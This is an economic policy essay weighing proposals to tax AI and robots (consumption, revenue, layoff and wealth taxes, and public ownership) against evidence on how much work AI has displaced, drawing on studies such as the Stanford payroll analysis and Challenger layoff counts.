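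A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Someone who saves the $100 for a year at 5 percent interest can then buy $84 worth of goods, 5 percent more than the $80 worth they could have bought a year earlier. A 40 percent tax on the interest would cut that reward to 3 percent. People might then save less, leaving less money for investment. Korinek and Lockwood therefore give taxes on the normal return to capital only a supporting role at this stage.

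This explains their judgments on particular AI taxes. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription or a cleaning robot's visit falls on consumption, while a tax on a factory's robots or a data center's chips makes investment more expensive. Because they would exempt businesses, the firm in Etzioni's example that emptied its call center would owe nothing.

The weakness of a consumption tax is that the very rich spend little of what they earn. Suppose an investor makes $1 billion from AI in a year and buys $20 million of goods. The 25 percent tax takes $5 million, or half a percent of her income. A clerk who spends his whole $50,000 income pays $10,000, or 20 percent. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government could tax each person's income minus savings, with higher rates for bigger spenders, and use the money to help people with less. They would also tax economic rents, or pure profit, such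 as monopoly profits in AI.

In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and reinvest it in data centers and power plants, leaving little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, because taking more now leaves less capital to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. On $100 trillion of AI capital, that would raise $4 trillion a year. They call this stage hypothetical, but they think robot and compute taxes belong mainly there.

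*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that other research also supports consumption taxes during the transition. Economists disagree more about taxing machines. Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz suggests that when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces labor can steer companies toward inventing tools that make workers more productive. The effect disappears once labor has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. These findings give Gates some theoretical support for a robot tax during the transition, when Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid one.

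### The Vanderbilt list

Congress has many more options than tokens and robots. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali groups them by who would pay, without recommending any one approach:

| Who pays | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Data center operators, owners and investors; cloud providers | 10 | Electricity tax, water fee, cloud computing tax |
| Data center operators; chip importers and exporters | 2 | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff |
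| AI model makers, platforms and data brokers | 3 | Data tax, data broker tax |
| AI companies and their business users | 10 | AI revenue tax, token tax, public ownership |
| Employers | 4 | Robot tax, equal taxes on labor and capital, layoff tax, displaced worker surcharge |
| Businesses, investors, wealthy people and heirs | 5 | Value-added tax, higher capital gains tax, wealth tax |

Only the four options for employers directly target a firm's choice between people and machines. Most of the others would raise money or make the industry pay for burdens it places on its neighbors, such as heavy water use.

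### A tax on AI revenue

An AI revenue tax takes a percentage of what a company earns from selling AI, as Greg Casar's House bill would. Senator Mark Kelly now favors a similar approach. On September 24 he introduced a bill for the AI Horizon Fund he had proposed earlier. It would tax the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

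A revenue tax is hardest on companies with thin profit margins. If two companies each sell $10 billion of AI, a 3 percent tax takes $300 million from each. That is 6 percent of the company's profit if it earns $5 billion, but 30 percent if it earns $1 billion. The tax could therefore hurt a struggling challenger more than a dominant firm with large rents.

A few large sellers are easy to find and audit. Deciding which sales count as AI is harder. If an office software subscription includes an AI assistant, the seller can say customers are paying mainly for the word processor.

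### Equal taxes on labor and capital

Etzioni would prefer to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. The MIT Stone Center (2026) also calls for equal tax treatment in *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*. It relies on the estimated tax rates that Adam Michel of the Cato Institute disputes.

Suppose a job costs $48,000 before tax if a person does it and $50,000 if a machine does. If tax adds 25 percent to the cost of the person and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the employer pays $60,000 for the person or $52,500 for the machine. She picks the machine, although it uses $2,000 more in resources. Under a reform that taxed both at 15 percent, the person would cost $55,200 and the machine $57,500, so she would keep the person.

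Equal treatment would not help that worker if the machine cost $20,000. It stops firms from automating for tax reasons but doesn't protect workers from machines that are much cheaper before tax. That makes it easier to defend than a special robot tax, but less useful if Gates is right about how cheap AI will become.

Congress could equalize taxes on labor and capital by raising those on capital, which Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid, or by cutting the payroll tax and finding other money for Social Security.

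### A tax on layoffs

A layoff tax charges an employer for each person it dismisses. American unemployment insurance already works a little like this, because employers whose former workers claim more benefits usually pay higher contributions, up to a limit. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued that a firm should pay the full cost of benefits for the workers it lays off, so that it takes that cost into account.

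A recent paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas makes a related case for taxing automation. As Santens (2026) describes it in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, they argue that firms are in an arms race they can't stop even when they know it will hurt them. The likely damage comes from lost customers. Suppose each of 100 firms can save $10,000 by replacing one worker, but the worker then spends less, which costs the 100 firms a total of $20,000 in profit. A firm that acts alone bears only $200 of that loss and gains $9,800. If all 100 do it, each saves $10,000 but loses $20,000. A tax of $19,800 per replacement, equal to the harm to the other firms, would remove the incentive. But that tax would be too high if displaced workers soon found new jobs and kept spending.

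A layoff tax can also discourage hiring, since an employer may hesitate to take on someone who would be expensive to dismiss. Etzioni observes that AI is reducing employment mainly through jobs that employers never advertise. A firm that shrinks because it doesn't replace people who leave would owe nothing. The tax would protect people who already have jobs, but it might make it harder for young people to find their first one.

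### Public ownership

Bernie Sanders's bill would tax three AI developers by taking shares for the public. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz developed the idea. The shares would give the public a voice inside the companies as well as revenue, according to an article for the LPE Project, a law and political economy forum. A company with 100 million shares would hand over half of itself by issuing another 100 million to the public. It wouldn't need cash, so it could pay the tax even while losing money.

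Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because the shares' value depends on how AI turns out. If AI stalls, the public gets little but also needs less help. If AI transforms the economy, the returns grow while tax revenue from wages shrinks. They are more skeptical of compulsory levies on existing capital. Such a levy doesn't discourage investment if nobody expects it and everyone believes it won't be repeated, but investors who have just lost half a company may not believe that.

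Ownership wouldn't slow automation. The government would earn more when its companies sold more AI, including AI that replaced workers, and it would also have to regulate those companies.

### Paying workers directly

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A plan that covers half the difference would pay $7,500 a year to someone whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000. A federal program for people over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade worked this way, paying up to $10,000 over two years. Paying $7,500 each to a million workers would cost $7.5 billion a year, compared with $80 billion for a million public jobs at $80,000 each. Wage insurance costs less because a new employer pays most of the worker's income, so it helps only people who can find work.

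Ron Wyden's October bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Robert Litan proposes transition insurance and estimates its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published for Brookings.

Scott Santens, who has long campaigned for a basic income, would combine payments with an automation tax. Employers could avoid the tax by sharing their gains from AI through lower prices, a four-day week at full pay, or a "Displacement Dividend" for workers they replace. An employer could choose the dividend and still automate as fast as before, but the replaced workers would get part of the savings.

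### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In April OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing a public wealth fund, a safety net that expands automatically and trials of a 32-hour week. The Next Web (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI suggested replacing lost wage-tax revenue with higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income and possibly on automated labor. The wealth fund would pay its returns directly to citizens, but The Decoder noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how to finance it.

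OpenAI has since reportedly offered the government between 1 and 5 percent of its shares (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. The yearly payment from those shares would be much smaller. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

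In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to recommend wage insurance and tax credits for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would consider a universal basic income. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he suggested paying for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects, according to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026).

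Both companies accept more taxation in principle, but much of what they suggest would cost them little for now. A company without profits would pay nothing under a higher corporate income tax, and shareholders pay capital gains tax only when they sell. A tax on revenue like the one in the House bill would cost the companies money immediately.

### Gates on taxing billionaires

Gates moved closer to these critics in November, when he told the Financial Times that tax systems would need to be able to "tax people with huge wealth". He said governments had the main responsibility for inequality and couldn't rely on voluntary giving as a safety net, as Pringle reported. Gates himself is giving away about $100 billion over 20 years, an average of $5 billion a year, which would fund only 62,500 public jobs at $80,000 each even if all of it went to them.

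The richest 1 percent of Americans own more than half of the nation's stock market wealth, so they are likely to receive much of the gain from AI. A tax on large fortunes would collect some of that gain without requiring anyone to define a token or a robot. At 2 percent a year, it would raise $20 billion from every $1 trillion of wealth. But Gates would still need another policy to slow automation.

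A wealth tax also has practical problems. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt have gone to lower-tax states while California considers a tax on billionaires. Moving to another state wouldn't avoid a federal tax, but private companies are difficult to value, and the Supreme Court might rule the tax unconstitutional.

### How the main instruments compare

Companies that pay a tax can often pass its cost on to customers through higher prices or to workers through lower pay.

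| Instrument | What is taxed | Does it discourage automation? | Who probably bears it | How easily is it avoided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on all users | Tokens or their price | A little at low rates | AI users and developers | Fairly easily, by running downloaded models |
| Token tax on consumers | Household purchases of AI | No | Households that pay for AI | Fairly easily, through free services or business accounts |
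| Robot tax | Robots or their use | Yes, where people and robots cost nearly the same | Firms that automate and their customers | Fairly easily, by using software or disputing the definition |
| AI revenue tax | AI companies' sales | A little at low rates | AI customers and investors | Large sellers can't hide, but can relabel some sales |
| Equal taxes on labor and capital | Capital more, or labor less | Yes, where tax now tips the choice | Mostly investors, if taxes on capital rise | Not easily at home, but some profits can move abroad |
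| Layoff tax | Dismissals | Yes, for existing jobs | Employers, and workers through lower pay or less hiring | Easily, by not replacing people who leave |
| Public ownership | Shares in AI companies | No | Existing shareholders | Not easily by the companies named in the law |
| General consumption tax | Household spending | No | All consumers, with poorer ones paying more of their income | Not easily for most purchases |
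| Tax on billionaires | Large fortunes | No | The very rich | A state tax by moving, and a federal one by undervaluing assets |

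## How much work AI has displaced so far

Whether governments need any of these taxes depends on how much work AI takes from people. Gates expects broader job losses than ever before and has warned that they could be permanent (Abraham, *Bill Gates warns AI could permanently wipe out jobs*).

People who debate how much work AI has displaced often conflate three claims: that AI can do the tasks in a job, that employers have replaced people with it, and that those people will find no other work. A model that can draft a contract displaces nobody until a law firm uses it in place of staff, and a paralegal who loses her job to it may find another within months.

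### What AI can do

Economists usually use "exposure" to measure what AI could do in an occupation. One widely used scale comes from Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues, who had the model GPT-4 rate the tasks in the US government's occupational database. A task scores 1 if a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average of its task scores. For example, if a claims clerk has ten tasks, and four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the job's exposure is 0.6.

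In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, and it expected about half of those jobs to benefit. People often quote the 60 percent figure as a forecast of job losses, but an exposure score doesn't predict what share of jobs AI will take, partly because demand can grow as work gets cheaper, as it did for cloth in the nineteenth century.

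The best supported of the three claims is that AI can do the tasks. In a 2025 OpenAI test of realistic office assignments, the best models matched or beat experienced professionals nearly half the time, and models have improved a lot since. But Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs.

### The Stanford payroll study

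Gates relies on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared headcounts with those in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

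| Workers | Change in headcount, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---:|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The study's main figure comes from the two rows on young workers in more and less exposed occupations. For every 100 young people in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those of young people in other occupations. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19 percent, compared with 15 percent by the same measure in July 2025. The original study is better known for a figure of 13 percent, which came from a different calculation that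 adjusted for conditions at each firm.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy.

These findings are consistent because young workers are a small part of the workforce. Exposed occupations employed about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. If they had grown as fast as the other occupations, they would have employed about 63 by June 2026, but they employed about 51, a shortfall of 12 jobs per 100 young workers. Workers that age are less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most 1.2 jobs per 100 workers of all ages, which growth elsewhere can easily hide.

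Employers also didn't need to lay anyone off to shrink their staff. Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts, and 20 leave or are promoted each year. If it hires only 15 replacements, it has 95 analysts a year later without any layoffs. Payroll data show roughly this pattern. Since 2022, young workers in occupations exposed to AI have become less likely to leave their employers or lose their jobs, but hiring has fallen by more than these departures. Etzioni made the same point about jobs that employers never advertise.

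The 19 percent gap can overstate how many people have lost out, because some of them probably took jobs in the comparison group. Suppose programming and electrical work would each have had 100 young workers, but five would-be programmers train as electricians instead. Programming then has 95 and electrical work 105. The Stanford measure would show a gap of almost 10 percent, although only five people changed course and all of them have work.

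### Whether AI caused the gap

The pattern has several features that would be expected if AI were the cause. Youth employment fell in occupations where Anthropic's data show people mostly using its model Claude to complete tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. The decline was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 percent for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap has also kept widening.

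Interest rates are a rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage firms from hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, their estimate of the fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

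Over-hiring during the pandemic is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap, but the gap barely changes when the economists leave out computer occupations and is only slightly smaller without technology firms. Technology companies recruited heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. From 2022, a change in tax law also made programmers more expensive for a time by stopping firms from immediately deducting software development costs.

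By mid-2020, youth employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment then fell another 17 points. If firms had only been correcting earlier over-hiring, the fall should have stopped around the end of 2022.

These numbers are a problem for the AI explanation, however, because the decline was slightly faster before ChatGPT's release than after it. The decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points since then, about 4.7 a year. AI may have taken over just as an earlier cause faded, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

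Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The economists treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

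The gap also looks much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points at ADP's clients but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where young workers in AI-exposed jobs did much better than others in the Census survey. A change in how the Bureau weighted its 2024 survey explains some of this difference. It still seems likely that young people have lost ground in white-collar business and that the gap for the whole country is well below 19 percent.

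The economists summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), where they add that their results have become more sensitive to technical choices when they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. They don't consider any single study definitive, including their own. Gates is right to cite their study as an early warning, but he can't use it to work out how many jobs AI has taken.

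### Studies that found little or no effect

The strongest evidence of a small effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of each person's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations that included software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, at employers that encouraged their use and at employers that didn't. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

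This design is better than Stanford's at isolating the effect of AI, because it compares people whose employers took different approaches to the same tool. But its data are older. The surveys ended in 2024, when most people used chatbots to draft text or answer questions and AI could not yet work alone for hours. A worker who saves 3 percent of her time gains about 15 minutes in an eight-hour day, which gives her employer little reason to cut her job.

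The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations in the United States changes. It adds up the change in every occupation's share of employment, treating rises and falls alike, and divides by two. If clerks go from 30 percent of workers to 25 and nurses from 20 to 25, the result is 5 percent, so one worker in 20 would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. The researchers compared recent changes in this measure with those after earlier inventions reached offices. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they described the labor market as broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. In their analysis of October 14, 2026, they again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists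 Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale index would show a collapse in office work, but it reveals little about people in their early twenties. If AI cut young programmers' jobs by a fifth and nothing else changed, programmers' share of all employment would fall by a small fraction of a percentage point.

According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. That counts against the view that AI has caused mass layoffs. But the government's monthly survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has applied for programming jobs since June and never held one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so this method can miss the group that the Stanford study found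 in trouble. Brookings also cites work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but began doing so in 2022, before ChatGPT could have been responsible.

Employers might also respond by holding down pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but estimated that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The effects were largest among the lowest-paid, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may have been a return to normal. The Stanford economists found that base pay had changed by similar amounts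 in more and less exposed occupations, so for now the evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on hiring.

### The official jobs figures

The latest official job figures were weak, but they did not clearly show that AI was the cause. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent.

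The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November because people left the labor force, meaning they neither had a job nor looked for one. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 in a month and 1 million in a year. Some of that decline may be people who lost their jobs to AI and stopped looking for work. But the population is also aging, and more people retire each year. Even if the government counted the whole million as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6 percent.

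Slow job growth is also a weaker sign of a poor job market than it used to be. Over three months the economy added an average of 47,000 jobs a month. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, for *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that by most estimates this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thinks firms can't find people to hire. If he is right, the country is short of workers, which is the opposite of what Gates fears.

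### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. By its count, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, and for 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026, up 160 percent on a year earlier. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported these totals in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs jump sixteenfold in November as a wave of restructuring reaches non-tech companies"). Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since Challenger began tracking it separately in 2023.

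Those numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so announced AI cuts come to less than 1 percent of all layoffs and dismissals for the year. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent to 692,510, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld 2026). More than half of that drop came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, so the drop makes the labor market look healthier than it is.

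Procter & Gamble may explain much of the November jump. The company said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Employers in Ohio, where it has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts in November, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Most of the workers affected by such a plan still have their jobs, and some will retire before the company cuts their positions.

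But the mix of employers citing AI for job cuts is changing in a way that fits Gates's forecast that its effects will be broad. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of AI, "What is different is who is citing it," and named insurers and makers of consumer products.

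The reasons employers give for job cuts are weak evidence of how much work AI has displaced. Some executives may tell investors that they are adopting AI to avoid admitting that sales are poor, while others may avoid mentioning AI because it angers staff and customers. Companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off have no layoffs to announce.

Asking workers gives a far higher number. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Jeffrey Dixon, the sociologist who commissioned it, also found that 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of 160 million workers would be 4.8 million people, about 22 times the Challenger total. Some of the difference must be real, since small firms and freelancers' clients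 rarely announce cuts. But workers often can't know why an employer cut their job, and in a sample this small, a dozen mistaken answers would add about one percentage point.

Freelancers may have felt the effect first. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used company spending records to study firms that had relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces. For each dollar these firms stopped spending on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. This is some of the most direct evidence that firms have replaced people with AI, and it suggests that a token tax of a few percent would hardly have deterred them. The finding doesn't show that total employment fell, because the firms may have spent the savings on other staff.

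### What industrial robots did to jobs

Industrial robots are the best-measured earlier case. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, when robots spread through car plants and other factories. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had. For example, if carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, an area with a tenth of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of two robots per thousand workers.

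A local boom might lead factories to buy robots and hire people at the same time, which could hide the jobs lost to robots. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, which a local American boom was unlikely to have caused. They found that each additional robot reduced employment in an area by about six jobs. The national loss was smaller, about 3.3 jobs per robot, because cheaper products helped employers elsewhere. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

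The total loss was around 400,000 jobs, or about 0.3 percent of employment in 2007. This is evidence that automation does not always create as many jobs as it destroys, at least within 17 years. It also shows that machines can do lasting damage in particular towns while barely affecting national figures.

Germany had more robots per worker, but Wolfgang Dauth and his colleagues found that growth in services made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots there between 1994 and 2014. Factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones. The Stanford economists see a similar pattern in American offices now. A drop in youth hiring can be the first sign of mass layoffs, but it can also be the main way a country adjusts.

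AI may spread faster than robots did, because factories had to redesign their production lines around robots. Robots also did a narrow range of work in a few industries, so a displaced welder could look for work in a warehouse or hospital that had no robots. Gates expects AI to compete for that next job as well. However, a language model often makes its user more productive, whereas a welding robot replaces the welder. Because of these differences, an estimate of jobs lost per robot can't be converted into jobs lost per AI subscription.

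AI's effect on jobs will also be harder to study than that of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo could compare places with many robots to places with few, but firms in every city can rent the same AI models, so researchers have fewer unaffected places for comparison.

### Whether displaced workers find other jobs

An older case bears more directly on whether job displacement is permanent. In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of its network, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used census records to follow the women who had been operators when their city switched over. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than operators in other cities, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.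 But the young women who came after them were no less likely to have jobs. They became secretaries or worked in restaurants instead.

Displacement therefore had lasting effects on many of the operators but not on the economy. Gates predicts that AI will be able to do the replacement jobs too, and that later generations will also lose out. Employment data to late 2026 don't show this, and couldn't yet. Most of the people affected so far are young workers whom employers didn't hire, and few studies have followed them since.

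The Labor Department surveys displaced workers every two years. In January 2024, about two-thirds of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, counting job losses during the previous three years. The survey records whether the employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished the position, but not whether a machine took over the work. A clerk replaced by AI therefore falls into the same category as one whose department merged with another.

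Better data would follow individual workers after they lose their jobs. States already hold records of unemployment claims and quarterly wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a research team in California has used the claims to find tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI. The next step would be to match these laid-off graduates with people of the same age, education and former pay who lost less exposed jobs in the same month, then compare how many in each group were working one, three and five years later, and what they earned. Most states' wage records don't include occupation, so employers would have to start reporting it.

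If people in the exposed group were less likely to find new jobs, that would show that AI makes job loss harder to recover from. To support Gates's larger claim, re-employment would also have to be low among people who had retrained, and the share of all working-age adults with jobs would have to fall when there was no recession. Researchers would also need to track school and college leavers, because a study of people who lost jobs would miss those who never found a first one.

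These answers will take years. A five-year follow-up of someone who lost a job at an insurer in November 2026 can't be completed until late 2031, about halfway through the decade in which Gates expects AI to transform most office work.

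## Whether a tax on AI would protect workers

A tax on AI can save a job only if it changes an employer's choice between a worker and AI. Gates thinks current law favors machines, so he argues in part that a tax would let workers compete fairly. How much that would help them depends on how cheap AI is before tax.

### What employers pay in tax on people and machines

A firm gains only a little by deducting a machine's full cost at once instead of over several years. On a $60,000 machine, a profitable firm that deducts the full cost at once saves $12,600 in corporate tax immediately. If the same saving were spread evenly over five years, it would be worth about $11,460 today at 5 percent interest. The extra $1,140 doesn't give the machine an advantage over a salary, because firms deduct wages at once too.

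A firm that borrows to buy a machine deducts the interest as well as the price. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) show in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that when the firm can deduct the whole price immediately, this amounts to a small subsidy if the lenders pay a lower tax rate than the firm. Firms rarely take out long loans to pay salaries, so the subsidy mostly goes to equipment.

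The clearest difference is payroll tax, which adds $4,590 to the cost of a $60,000 employee but nothing to the cost of a robot or an AI subscription. The difference is proportionally smaller for highly paid staff because Social Security tax applies only to earnings below a ceiling. An employer owes $17,239 on a $400,000 salary, or 4.3 percent, compared with 7.65 percent on the $60,000 salary.

Acemoglu and his co-authors combined the various taxes into effective rates. They put the rate on labor at 25.5 percent, which includes both halves of the payroll tax and about 10 percent in income tax. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs explain about half of the decline before 2017.

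Adam Michel of the Cato Institute disputes this comparison. ITIF, the think tank that later published Ostertag's case against a compute tax, also disputed it in 2020 and warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth.

Even if the estimates are right, they are easy to misread because the labor rate applies to everything an employer spends on a worker, while the equipment rate applies only to the yearly return on the money invested in a machine, after depreciation. Suppose a $100,000 machine loses 13.9 percent of its value a year, the average for equipment, and its owner wants a 4.2 percent return after tax. The machine must earn about $18,300 a year if the return is taxed at 5 percent, and about $19,600 if it is taxed at 26.65 percent, the rate that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate would be best. Raising the tax rate more than fivefold makes the machine only 7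 percent more expensive to use.

Full expensing began to phase out in 2023, and by the start of 2025 firms could immediately deduct only 40 percent of the cost of most new equipment. The tax law of July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for equipment bought after January 19 of that year. It also restored the immediate deduction for the cost of developing software in the United States. Payroll tax rates stayed the same. The 5 percent estimate assumed full expensing, so it fits current law better than the 10 percent estimate.

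An office that rents AI by the token buys no equipment, but its supplier does. Ramzanali lists bonus depreciation, the rule that allows expensing, among the tax breaks that help fund the AI boom. By the arithmetic above, expensing lets a profitable data center owner charge about 2 percent less for the use of its hardware than a five-year write-off would. That advantage is real but small for an office comparing an AI bill with a salary.

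### One employer's choice

A 7.65 percent tax on AI spending would match the rate of the employer's half of the payroll tax. The government could instead charge a flat $4,590 for each $60,000 job that AI takes over, which is what the employer used to pay in payroll tax on that salary. The table shows both options for an AI system that costs as much as the employee's salary and one that costs a tenth as much.

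| Yearly cost to the employer | AI priced at $60,000 | AI priced at $6,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employee, with payroll tax | $64,590 | $64,590 |
| AI, untaxed | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| AI with a 7.65 percent tax | $64,590 | $6,459 |
| AI with a flat charge of $4,590 | $64,590 | $10,590 |

Either tax would make an AI that costs $60,000 a year as expensive as the employee, but both would fall far short for one that costs $6,000. The flat charge raises ten times as much from the $6,000 AI as the percentage tax does, but the employer still saves $54,000 a year by using the AI. The government would have to tax that AI at about 977 percent to make it cost as much as the employee.

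Both taxes save the job when the AI would cost between $60,000 and $64,590 before tax. If the AI costs less than $60,000, the employer automates under either tax. Eliminating the employer's payroll tax has the same limit, because the employee would still cost $60,000.

While AI still makes mistakes, a token tax can stop an employer from replacing an employee, but it may save very little human work. Suppose the AI costs $6,000 and the employer has to spend another $58,000 on people to check its work. Replacing the employee then saves only $590, so a 10 percent token tax, which adds $600, would prevent it. But without the tax, the employer would have spent almost as much on checkers as it spends on the employee.

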